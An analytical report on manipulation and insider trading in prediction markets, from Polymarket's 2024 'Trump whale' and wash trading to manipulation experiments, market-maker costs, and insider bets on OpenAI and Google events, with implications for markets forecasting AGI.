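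The case that drew the most attention began in August 2024, when Trump and Harris were roughly level on Polymarket and a Frenchman who called himself Théo started betting several million dollars on Trump. He told The Wall Street Journal that he spread his purchases over days and weeks to avoid a price spike, and that he opened three more accounts when other traders noticed the first and stopped offering him good prices. By late October he held about a quarter of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and more than 40% of those on his winning the popular vote. The Journal put his bets at more than $30 million, while Bloomberg's *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024) reported more than $45 million.

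Trump's price had reached 62% by then, according to Swissinfo. Théo's bets pushed it up, but nobody separated their effect from that of the news, so it is unknown how much they distorted the price, if at all. Forecasts had already disagreed before the price rose. Sethi noted that in September, Harris was ahead on FiveThirtyEight and PredictIt but behind on Polymarket and in the Silver Bulletin forecast.

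Théo denied any political aim, saying "My intent is just making money." He thought pollsters were missing Trump voters, as they had in 2016 and 2020. According to The Block, he also commissioned a poll to check a pattern he had seen elsewhere, in which Trump did better when pollsters asked people how their neighbours would vote. Polymarket investigated and found no sign of manipulation, though it had an interest in finding none. The Wall Street Journal could not confirm that the money was his own or rule out links to Trump's allies.

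Théo's trading fits his explanation fairly well, because he tried to buy without moving the price, while a manipulator would want it to jump. His use of extra accounts is more ambiguous, because it would also have made one buyer look like several. After Trump won, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis linked nine accounts to Théo, with a combined profit of nearly $79 million. That profit doesn't settle his motive, since a manipulator who backed the winner would also have made money.

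Théo's case also shows that a large trader can make a price misleading whether or not he intends to manipulate it. The Wall Street Journal noted that Polymarket was small enough for one rich person with strong opinions to move its prices. During the campaign, its price partly reflected his view of the polls. That view may have been well founded, but a reader who took the price for the combined judgement of thousands of people was mistaken.

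### Fake trading

Traders can also fake trading volume, which is usually taken as a sign that a market's price deserves attention. In wash trading, the online version of the wash bets on Wall Street, the same person or group controls the accounts on both sides of a trade. In October 2024, when Polymarket gave Trump a 67% chance and reported $2.7 billion in bets on the presidential race, two research firms found evidence of widespread wash trading there (Schwartz (2024), in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*).

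Researchers at Columbia University later estimated how common wash trading was on Polymarket, where trades are visible on a public blockchain. They looked for wallets (trading accounts) that traded often with each other and seldom with anyone else, and flagged 14% of the platform's 1.26 million wallets, Fortune (2025) reported. Wash trading may have made up about 60% of all trading in December 2024, 5% in May 2025 and 20% in early October 2025. These are estimates based on trading patterns, because the researchers could not see who owned the wallets.

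Wash trades need not distort a price, because the buyer and seller are the same person or are working together. They mainly make a market look busier than it is. If 60% of a market's $1 million in published volume is fake, only $400,000 reflects anyone's judgement, and a reader who relies on the published figure will overestimate how hard the price is to move.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first since Kalshi and Polymarket became widely known. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted $133 million in bets on congressional races by 10 August, more than the $92 million for the whole 2024 cycle. The platforms had opened 7,466 markets on these races, up from 463 in 2024, so the average market drew much less money. The new markets covered turnout, margins of victory and endorsements as well as winners.

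Of these markets, 87% had less than $10,000 in trading. In 69% of those with open orders, a single $100 order would have moved the price by at least 5 cents. Most of the money went to a few famous contests. On Kalshi, 50 races drew 95% of the money, which left less than $5 million for all the others.

A few traders also dominated the betting on Polymarket, where the researchers could examine individual wallets. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume, down from 83% in 2024, and ten wallets accounted for 17%. Those ten had bet on 426 of the 470 seats. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher. None of this shows that anybody manipulated a price, since the ten wallets may be run by skilled traders or by automated programs that trade on every market.

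People can also try to move a market's price with false information. In August somebody published a fake poll. It may not have been an attempt to rig the markets, but Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reported growing concern that others would try to do so with polls, social media campaigns or other misinformation. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, expected partisans and perhaps foreign governments to look for ways to game the markets. A fake poll costs less than placing large orders, because it persuades honest traders to move the price with their own money. It would also be hard to detect in trading records, which would show many independent people buying.

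Campaigns already use betting market odds to promote their candidates. Eric Swalwell, then a candidate, posted a Kalshi chart that showed him leading and later suspended his campaign. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* cites him as an example but doesn't suggest that anybody manipulated the odds. Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, reported that officials worried large bets could affect fundraising or discourage people from voting.

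The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator responsible for Kalshi, has warned that odds could influence voters. The exchanges it regulates may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, a rule that is hard to reconcile with markets in which $100 moves the price by 5 cents. Federal law also forbids people to manipulate the prices of these contracts, but the ban is hard to enforce because the CFTC has to show more than a price movement. Two economists who closely studied a complete record of the Romney buyer's trades still could not prove a motive. Polymarket's original site was also difficult for the CFTC to police in 2024 because it did not permit American users. The company launched a separate site under US regulation before the midterms.

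Betting grew rapidly in the autumn. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reported more than $1.48 billion in bets on the November elections, close to the $1.4 to $1.6 billion that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective had projected in August. The markets correctly favoured the Democrats to take both houses of Congress. They got some individual races wrong, including the one in South Carolina, a conservative state that the Democrat Annie Andrews won. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and similar data for most of the campaign, but did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date.

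These reviews measured accuracy, not manipulation. Markets could forecast the big races correctly even if many prices in small races were distorted, or if distortions in the big races had disappeared by election day. The New York Times also raised the possibility that one trader's winning Senate bets were insider trading, but *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) disputed this.

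### Do manipulated prices still recover quickly?

Rhode and Strumpf's finding that prices soon recover remains the main reason for optimism. The table compares their cases with the later ones.

| Market | Money behind the attempt | Price movement | Recovery | Intent to move the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1880–1944 (presidential races) | Unknown | 2 to 12 points | Within days | Alleged |
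| Iowa, 2000 | $3,116 in 11 trades | 4% on average | 12 hours, or a day late in the campaign | Certain |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | About $20,000 | 44 points | Minutes | Alleged |
| Intrade, 2012 | Almost $7 million | Held Obama's price at about 70 on election day | After several hours, when the trader stopped | Likely |
| Polymarket, September 2024 | About $2.5 million from one trader | Too little to keep Harris ahead | Attempt failed | Very likely |
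| Polymarket, autumn 2024 | $30 million to $45 million | Part of a rise from about 50% to 62% | Not measured | Suspected and denied |

Prices recovered fastest after sudden attacks that ended within minutes. A price that drops 44 points without any news is probably wrong, so other traders can easily recognise such an attack and profit by trading the price back. The Romney buyer kept adding money and chose a believable price, so other traders had less reason to suspect it and needed far more money to correct it. A patient trader can therefore keep a price wrong for longer than Rhode and Strumpf's cases suggest, but only by accepting large losses if the bet is bad.

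Some markets now also allow much larger bets. Iowa's $500 limit kept manipulators' bets small, and as of 2025 PredictIt allowed $3,500 per market (*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026)), whereas one person could bet over $30 million on Polymarket. Without a limit, manipulators can bet more, but so can the traders who would correct a false price. Removing the limit may therefore make manipulation harder in a busy market, but in a market with a hundred traders, few of them rich, it mainly helps whoever has the most money to bet.

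Rhode and Strumpf studied mostly presidential races and noted that these markets were large, had few possible outcomes, and had traders who disagreed with each other. Most of the 7,466 midterm markets were nothing like that. Even in Rhode and Strumpf's own data, the alleged attacks had longer effects once local races were included. A later field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), found that some price changes do not quickly reverse.

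News coverage can now spread a market price that is wrong for only a few hours. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, has an agreement with Polymarket, and Kalshi has similar ones with CNN, CNBC and Fox. Ibrahim and Zaki's *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles that quoted the odds. It found 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with unusually heavy buying or selling in one direction. In the days after such a move, journalists quoted that market's odds about 33% more often than usual.

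This shows that large one-sided price moves and press attention tend to occur together, but not that moving a price causes coverage, since journalists may have been reacting to the same news as the traders. If a price recovers by the evening, that morning's article can still contain the earlier price, and the editors have no particular reason to correct it.

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated how much trading accompanies each five-point move that journalists cite. They divided the amount normally traded during a five-point move by the share of such moves that journalists cited. If a move takes $50,000 and journalists cite one in twenty, for example, the estimate is $1 million. The estimates were between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and famous markets, because the markets that are cheap to move seldom make the news. They concluded that the likeliest targets are the few prominent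 markets that journalists already follow, and that someone with a large stake in the forecast could easily afford to move one.

The estimate counts the money traded, which could be much more than the money lost. The September 2024 group traded millions and lost thousands. But that group failed, and a trader who repeatedly moved a prominent price would attract attention, as the Romney buyer and Théo did.

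### What this means for markets on AI

All of these cases concern elections, where people who bet against a false price collect their winnings on a set date, usually only weeks away, but those who do the same in a market on the arrival of AGI may wait years.

Suppose a contract on AGI before 2031 should trade at 60 cents, but a manipulator keeps it at 65. A trader who notices can buy "No" for 35 cents when it is worth 40 on average, an expected gain of about 14%. That would be an excellent return on an election two weeks away, but over four years it is about 3.4% a year, with a 60% chance of losing the whole stake. Few traders would bother unless the platform paid interest on their money, so a small distortion of a distant AI forecast could last much longer than the same distortion in a presidential market.

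Manipulators face the same delay. To keep the price at 65 cents, they must leave their money in the contract or keep buying whenever others sell, and they too earn little while they wait. The cheapest target would be a thinly traded market shortly before an event that draws attention to its price, such as an AI company's share sale or a vote on an AI bill. Manipulators would then need the price to stay wrong only until someone quoted it. A company's backers might want a high probability of AGI to impress investors, and campaigners might want a high probability of disaster to impress legislators.

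## How long does a manipulated price stay wrong?

A false price lasts until somebody bets enough money against it. The economist Robin Hanson argues that traders will do so because they can profit by betting against the manipulator. Evidence from election markets only partly supports him. Traders reversed sudden attacks within minutes, but the Romney buyer on Intrade held a false price for hours. Researchers had to guess what the prices in these markets would have been without manipulation, whereas they can measure this in an experiment.

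### Why manipulators might make prices more accurate

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who doubted that a prediction market on climate change could resist the fossil-fuel industry. Yglesias thought polluters might happily lose money there if a false price weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson replied that rich manipulators would improve the market. Their trades carry no information about the climate, so on average they lose money to traders who have some. The chance to win that money attracts more of those traders and encourages them to do more research.

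Suppose working out the true chance of an event takes $500 worth of a trader's time, but an informed trader can expect to win only $300 in the market. Nobody does the work, so the price remains a rough guess. If everyone knows manipulators will lose another $400, an informed trader can expect to win $700, and the research becomes worthwhile.

Hanson accepts that a particular purchase pushes the price up, because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. But he argues that when people expect manipulators to be present, prices are closer to the truth on average, across everything that manipulators might want and traders might know.

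Hanson and Oprea (2009) modeled the argument mathematically in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. A manipulator wants the price to be near some target. The other traders do not know the target, but they can correct for its average. For example, if they expect an AI company's backers to push a contract up by 5 points, they treat a price of 65 cents as 60, and the push has no effect on average. Only the unpredictable part of the target distorts the price. The more uncertain traders are about the target, the more an informed trader can earn, so in the model this uncertainty can make prices more accurate on average.

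The argument assumes that informed traders notice the false price and have the money to bet against it. Hanson expected the effect in real-money markets that almost anyone can join, but he acknowledged that the theory depends on assumptions and doesn't guarantee the effect.

### Laboratory markets

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in 2006 with an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told each half of the traders a different amount that it would not pay, so the traders together had enough information to work out the right one. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median trading price, so they had a reason to push the price up. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation did not make prices less accurate.

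In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who watched the market but did not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private hint that was right two times out of three. The observers, who had no hints, guessed the value from the trading and earned a fixed sum if they were right. The manipulators kept their trading profits and earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed a particular value. They tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

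In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) thought these tests had been too easy on the market, because the manipulators had to bear their own trading losses and each had a reason to leave the expensive trades to the others. They therefore gave one manipulator at a time a third of all the money in the market and told that person the asset's true value. The manipulators' pay, up to $12.50 a round, depended on how much the forecasters watching the market had invested in the wrong answer, not on their own trading results.

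These manipulators made prices useless as a guide. Without them, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all the traders' hints, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. With them, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters new to the experiment did worse than chance, investing more in an answer when it was wrong.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds. Hanson expects manipulators to lose money to better-informed traders, but nobody in this experiment was better informed than the manipulator. A real manipulator would rarely be in that position, although an AI company trying to hide its own release plans would come close. Deck and colleagues also ran only one group of eight traders for each version, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

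They found that the balance of unfilled offers to buy and sell still contained information when prices did not, because manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but placed only 22% of the offers. The forecasters who earned the most paid attention to this balance. It would not have helped on Intrade in 2012, where the suspected manipulator used large unfilled orders to hold the price.

### Random bets on 817 markets

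Laboratory markets last a few minutes and involve a handful of people. *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, reports the first experiment to test manipulation across hundreds of working markets, using the site Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets between December 2023 and April 2024. For each market they chose at random whether to bet "yes" until the price had risen 5 points, bet "no" until it had fallen 5 points, or do nothing. They then recorded the price every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

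Real news moved prices in all the markets, but because the choice between "yes" and "no" bets was random, news was equally likely to favour either group. A lasting gap between the two groups must therefore have come from the bets.

| Time after the bet | Average gap between "yes" and "no" markets | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | About 10 points | None |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
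| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi registered a plan before the experiment, also called *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, in which they expected a gap of about 3 points after a week. The actual gap was two and a half times as large. The 60-day estimate is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero. By then 46 of the markets had resolved, and the gap in the 771 still open was 5.9 points.

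The bets also cost no more than $2 each. Manifold users bet with a play currency called mana, and 100 mana cost a dollar at the time. The researchers excluded any market that they could not move by 5 points for 200 mana.

Some markets resisted better than others:

- Markets with an above-median number of traders closed 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. In the quarter with the most traders, the figure was 37%.
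- Where Metaculus had the same question, the gap closed by 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere. Only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart there, so this difference could be due to chance.
- Markets with recent trading had a gap of 4.9 points after a week, and those without had 8.1.

The gap remained in every group that Rasooly and Rozzi examined. They did not assign these features at random, so a busy market's price may have been harder to move for some other reason, such as a better-known topic.

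### Why other traders did not finish the job

Anyone who thought a price was 5 points too high could have bet against it, and many evidently did. Rasooly and Rozzi use a simulation to explain why such bets may not fully correct the price. In their basic version, eleven traders have estimates of the probability spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, the optimists reduce their "yes" bets and the pessimists increase their "no" bets. But because all of them dislike risk and have limited money, the price moves on average only about 40% of the way back to 50%, even though the manipulation hasn't changed anyone's estimate.

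A manipulated price recovers less if traders move their own beliefs partly toward it. In the extreme case where every trader adopts the market price as their own belief, the price does not recover at all. This fits the Metaculus result, since a trader who can look up another forecast has less reason to learn from the market price. Prices recover more when there are more traders with more money between them, and when those traders agreed with each other beforehand.

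Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes are less persuasive and fade faster, as the sudden attack on Bush's price in 2004 did. They also think their results understate the danger, because they bet only once in each market and a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly.

### Does play money carry over to real money?

Manifold's users had some financial reason to correct a false price, though a weaker one than Polymarket's users had. During the experiment, they could convert mana into charity donations at the same rate of 100 to the dollar. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut mana's donation value to a tenth, users hurried to give at the old rate, and donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than 200-fold in value within a week. This suggests that they didn't see mana as worthless points.

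Prices on Manifold have also been well calibrated. But according to the experiment's registered plan, users could not exchange mana for dollars, so nobody could make money from a price difference between Manifold and a real-money site. Traders on Intrade and Betfair could profit from price differences, at least when they had money on the right site.

In September 2024 Manifold began to offer markets in Sweepcash, a currency that users could redeem for about a dollar each, less a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets, pushing prices 4 points up or down. The average bet cost $15.72. Prices in the markets pushed up were above those in the markets pushed down on each of the six days with complete data, though the gap shrank considerably. Among markets with trading in the previous day, 43% of the gap closed in the Sweepcash markets and 51% in the mana markets.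 Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025, which ended the experiment a day early.

So switching to real money made little difference on the same website with the same kind of user. But these markets were tiny. The average Sweepcash market had seen only $176 of trading before the researchers bet, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on markets worth millions.

Hanson's argument implies that a manipulated price recovers faster in a large market, because traders can make more money by correcting it. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change of the same size would last longer there, because undoing it would take more money and traders would take an expensive bet more seriously. There are too few election cases to settle this.

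### How much of the money does a manipulator need?

Simulations can at least test large bets. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Bridget Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a very rich trader with a fixed and mistaken opinion. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error, or about 67 times the average ordinary trader's budget, though this figure depends on how mistaken the whale is.

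Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the size of the error. The market settles where the whale's buying matches everybody else's selling. If the whale has a share ρ of the money and thinks that the contract is worth W, while the others correctly think that it is worth η, the price becomes

price = (1 − ρ) × η + ρ × W.

The price is therefore off by ρ × (W − η), the whale's share of the money times how far the whale's valuation is from the true value. If a contract is worth 50 cents and a whale with a quarter of the money values it at 90 cents, the price is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 = 60 cents.

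In the simulation that gave the 40% figure, the whale overvalued the contract by only 10 points, so the formula gives an error of 4 points. A whale who overvalued it by 40 points would cause the same error with 10% of the money. Manipulators can act as if they held extreme opinions, so 40% is not a safe threshold.

The simulated distortions were temporary, though they lasted longer when the other traders were slow to change their minds. Moderate copying of the market price made little difference, but when traders relied on the price alone, it swung back and forth and recovered more slowly.

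Several of the simulation's assumptions make it easier for the market to correct a wrong price. The ordinary traders receive a new private signal in every period, the signals are right on average, and the traders' errors are independent of each other. An election forecaster with new polls every day is in a somewhat similar position. The simulation also makes correction harder by not letting new traders join when the price goes wrong, although their arrival is central to Hanson's argument. It does show why they might join, since well-informed traders earned more when there was a whale to bet against.

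### What an attack costs and what correcting it pays

A simple market makes the incentives easy to calculate. Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of whatever people buy. Under the logarithmic version, which Hanson invented, a setting called b determines how much money it takes to move the price. To move it from p to r, a trader buys

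b × ln[ r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r)) ] "yes" shares, at a total cost of b × ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − r) ].

Suppose b is $1,000 and the true chance of the event is 50%. A manipulator who wants to raise the price from 50% to 70% buys 847 shares for about $511. Each share has an even chance of paying $1, so the shares are worth about $424 on average, and the manipulator expects to lose about $87.

Someone who knows the correct probability is 50% can push the price back by buying 847 "no" shares for $336. These are also worth $424 on average, so the expected gain is $87, which equals the manipulator's expected loss.

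| False price (the true chance is 50%) | Manipulator pays | Corrector pays | Manipulator's expected loss and corrector's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $105 | $95 | $5 |
| 60% | $223 | $182 | $20 |
| 70% | $511 | $336 | $87 |
| 90% | $1,609 | $588 | $511 |

The reward for correcting a price shrinks much faster than the error does. Moving the price by 20 points costs the manipulator 17 times as much, in expected losses, as moving it by 5. Correcting a 5-point error earns only $5 on average, which may be why the Manifold prices stayed wrong for so long. Even the $87 for correcting a 20-point error may not be worth the time it takes to find out that the price is wrong. If the research takes three hours, the expected profit is $29 an hour, with an even chance of losing the $336 stake.

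A lone corrector also has to wait for the event to resolve. With this kind of market maker, selling the "no" shares straight back returns only the $336 and moves the price back to 70%. The corrector can profit early only if other traders push the price below 50%. On a contract that settles in four years, the gain of $87 on $336 is about 5.9% a year.

All the dollar amounts rise in proportion to b. With b at $100,000, the same attack would cost $51,083, and a trader who corrected it would make about $8,700, enough to interest a professional. Hanson's argument is strongest at this scale. The manipulator would also lose about another $8,700, on average, each time they had to push the price again.

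In a thin market, a manipulator can therefore succeed for very little money. A company that wanted to show investors a 70% chance of success might readily pay $87 to do so.

### When people stop trusting prices

Even after a manipulated price has corrected itself, it doesn't help an official who no longer trusts it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied this problem with students at the University of Exeter in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*. In each round, eight traders spent two minutes trading contracts on which of three possibilities was true. Each trader knew one that was false, and together they had enough information to identify the true one. Four "managers" then looked at the prices and voted on what to do.

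The managers each gained 400 points if they chose the policy that matched the truth, lost 400 if they chose the wrong one, and gained 100 if they did nothing. Acting on the price was therefore worthwhile if it had at least a 62.5% chance of being right, since 0.625 × 400 − 0.375 × 400 = 100.

In about half of the rounds, two traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In some groups, everyone knew at the start of a round whether manipulators were present. In others, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that the chance was 50%.

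Without manipulators, the contract with the highest price was the true one in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, that share fell to 75% if everyone knew about them and 68% if not. The manipulators mostly made prices less clear rather than pushing a wrong contract to the highest price.

The prices were therefore still worth following. A group of managers who always followed them would have averaged about 200 points a round at 75% accuracy and about 144 at 68%, compared with 100 for always doing nothing. But the managers often ignored the prices or voted against them, and when there were manipulators in the market, the managers earned less than 100 points a round on average.

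Suspicion alone also reduced the managers' gains. When no manipulators were present but the managers could not be sure, prices pointed to the truth 95% of the time, yet the managers still missed out on 37% of what they could have gained. A market may become less useful if enough people believe that somebody might be manipulating it, even when nobody is.

The students had only two minutes of trading to look at, whereas a real official could ask experts or check other markets. But an official's problem would be harder than the managers', because nobody would tell the official the chance of manipulation, as the managers were told it was exactly 50%.

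### What this suggests for AGI markets

No researcher has run a manipulation experiment on contracts that settle years from now. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025 and said that those resolving around 2030 might be easier to manipulate. Their sample included many questions about AI, but only short-term ones, so any conclusions about AGI markets are inferences.

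A false price on a thinly traded AGI contract would probably last longer than the false prices on Manifold did. One reason is that traders who correct it must wait years for their money. Traders also disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and in the simulations disagreement made false prices last longer. Nor do they get regular evidence, like election polls, that could show the price is wrong. The main protection is Metaculus's own AGI estimate, which traders can compare with the price, although the two questions often have different criteria.

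Traders would also find it hard to correct for manipulation because they may not know which way the manipulator wants to push the forecast. One AI company may want the market to predict an early date to attract investors, while another may want a late date to keep regulators away. In Hanson and Oprea's model, this kind of uncertainty increases informed traders' profits and so makes the market more accurate. But that requires people who have good information about the date of AGI and are willing to bet on it, and those who know the most may work for the companies with an interest in the price.

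Short-term AI contracts, such as those on which company will have the best model at the end of the month, settle quickly based on a public ranking. A heavily traded one should therefore behave more like a presidential market.

Distrust could do as much damage as manipulation. Suppose a market correctly puts the chance of a serious AI accident within five years at 30%, and officials dismiss the figure because campaigners could have moved the price there for a few hundred dollars. They would be right that manipulation was possible, but they would be ignoring a sound warning.

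## Do insiders improve or corrupt markets on AI?

The people who know most about the next AI model work for the company building it, and prediction markets let them bet on it. Suppose a contract pays out if a company releases a new model by Friday. An engineer who has seen the launch plan can buy "Yes". Trading on this inside knowledge usually makes the price more accurate. But an engineer who has bought "No" can find a reason to delay the launch until Monday, which changes the event. If the contract is about which company leads a public ranking, a trader can cast fake votes to move a company up. This changes the source that settles the bet without changing the quality of the models.

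Changing the event and changing the source are both outcome manipulation. Other traders can profit from correcting a manipulated price, but if someone manipulates the outcome to match a false price, the traders who were right lose their money.

### Bets on OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bets moved prices.

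The other AI cases are less certain. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched Polymarket's public trading records and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. The table lists the best-documented cases, along with one criminal case involving Google.

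| Event | Bets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023 | A new wallet won over $16,000 and never bet again | Suspicion |
| Launch of OpenAI's browser, 2025 | 13 new wallets staked $309,486 in the 40 hours before | Suspicion |
| Release of GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Four accounts won over $13,000 between them | Suspicion |
| Confidential Google data, October to December 2025 | One account won about $1.2 million | Criminal charges |
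| Unspecified OpenAI information | Unknown | OpenAI dismissed the employee |

In the GPT-5.2 case, described by The Information, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, which it did on the 11th. An outsider who followed the rumours could have made the same bet. The browser bets look more suspicious because 13 new wallets appeared at once, but that count covers only wallets that bet on the right outcome. If 40 other new wallets had bet on the wrong date that week, the success of those 13 would look much more like luck.

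In the largest case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that a software engineer used an internal Google tool to place bets worth about $2.75 million. These appear to be the bets on Google's annual "Year in Search" results that Roberts (2026) had described nearly two months earlier in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*. The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

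### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended insiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If an engineer who knows the launch date buys "Yes" until the price reaches 90%, anyone who sees the price learns something the company has not announced.

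There is evidence that a few well-informed traders do more than the crowd to make prices accurate. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Gómez-Cram and colleagues compared the profits of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts with what luck could produce, and found that 3.14% of the accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices to the right level. One of the researchers says in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets called 78% of the results correctly, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts.

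But well-informed traders aren't necessarily insiders. Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information, while about 54,000 accounts (3.14% of 1.72 million) were well informed. Even if all 1,950 were insiders, more than 95% of the informed accounts would belong to people who were just good at forecasting. Insiders may still have been important in particular markets, because these counts don't measure how much each account contributed.

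Insiders also tend to trade late. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket wallets that made about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. People who have to prepare for an event get little use from a forecast that becomes accurate only an hour beforehand.

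The same holds for a product launch. Suppose a contract trades at 20% for a month, insiders push it to 90% in the last 40 hours, and the launch happens. The Brier score averaged over the month improves only from 0.64 to about 0.61. Insiders could improve it much more by trading weeks earlier, but launch plans are less certain then, and an employee who bets early may lose money if the launch slips.

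The main objection is that insiders drive out everyone else. Suppose a dealer quotes prices on a contract with an even chance of paying $1. Of every 100 orders, 30 come from an insider who knows the answer, and the other 70 are equally likely to be "buy" or "sell". If the answer is "yes", the dealer receives 65 orders to buy, and if it is "no", only 35. An order to buy therefore raises the chance of "yes" to 65%, and the dealer must charge at least 65 cents to avoid losing money. A careful outsider who estimates the chance at 60% after doing research would have made 10 cents a share, on average, by buying at 50 cents. At 65 cents the outsider can't profit from the research and stops doing it.

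Robin Hanson argues that manipulators fund other people's research by losing money to informed traders. Insiders have the opposite effect because they take money from everyone else, which makes research less rewarding. The market can then become very accurate just before an event but less accurate for most of the time it is open.

So far there is little sign that insiders are driving other traders away. Polymarket's daily active users more than tripled in the year to early 2026, to over 150,000, while stories about insiders multiplied. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites a study of Kalshi by Bartlett and O'Hara, which found that dealers charged only modestly more in markets with more informed trading, because ordinary traders consistently overbet one side and the dealers profited from that. Many users may simply enjoy betting. But losing even a few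 traders can harm a small AI market if they are the ones who did the research.

Employees' incentives are a second problem. A market lets an employee profit from knowing a launch date, either by trading on it or by tipping off a friend. A company that sees its plans reflected in a market price has reason to tell fewer of its staff. An employee with some control over the date can do more damage. Suppose traders are confident that a model will come out by Friday, so a "No" share, which pays $1 if it doesn't, costs 20 cents. Someone who buys $5,000 worth and then delays the launch past Friday over a minor bug makes $20,000. The delay may cost the company far more, but the employee doesn't pay for it.

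Someone could also fool other traders on purpose. Some trading programs look for bets that resemble an insider's, such as a large bet from a new account, and copy them. Anyone can place such bets, so a manipulator who opened a dozen new wallets and bet on an early release might get the programs to push the price further with their owners' money.

### What the longshot bets show

The best measurements come from markets on politics and war. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi examined all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. They defined a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 that one wallet placed within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are right, longshots should win no more than 35% of the time.

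Across all markets, 14% of the 66,425 longshots won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military action. Winning longshots also came late, outnumbering losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before military markets closed.

The collective also compared the records of wallets that bet on longshots. In election markets, which have few insiders because millions of voters decide the outcome, 11% of these wallets had a perfect or nearly perfect record. In markets on decisions made by a small group, such as a military command or a central bank, 18% did. The 11% is a useful baseline because a wallet that wins its only longshot bet also has a perfect record.

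These figures do not prove insider trading. Longshots did well in the 2024 presidential election because the markets underestimated Donald Trump. The 52% is also less reliable than the number of bets suggests, since many wallets can win on the same event. In June 2025, for example, 19 longshots across three markets depended on a single American strike on Iran, and eight wallets made $1.8 million from it. A few surprising strikes could raise the average a lot.

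AI companies resemble the high-risk group in one respect, because a fairly small number of people decide when to release a model and many more know the date. But longshots won less often in technology, one of the collective's nine categories, than in politics. That is mildly reassuring about AI markets as a whole, though an average over all technology markets could hide a problem in the few about release dates.

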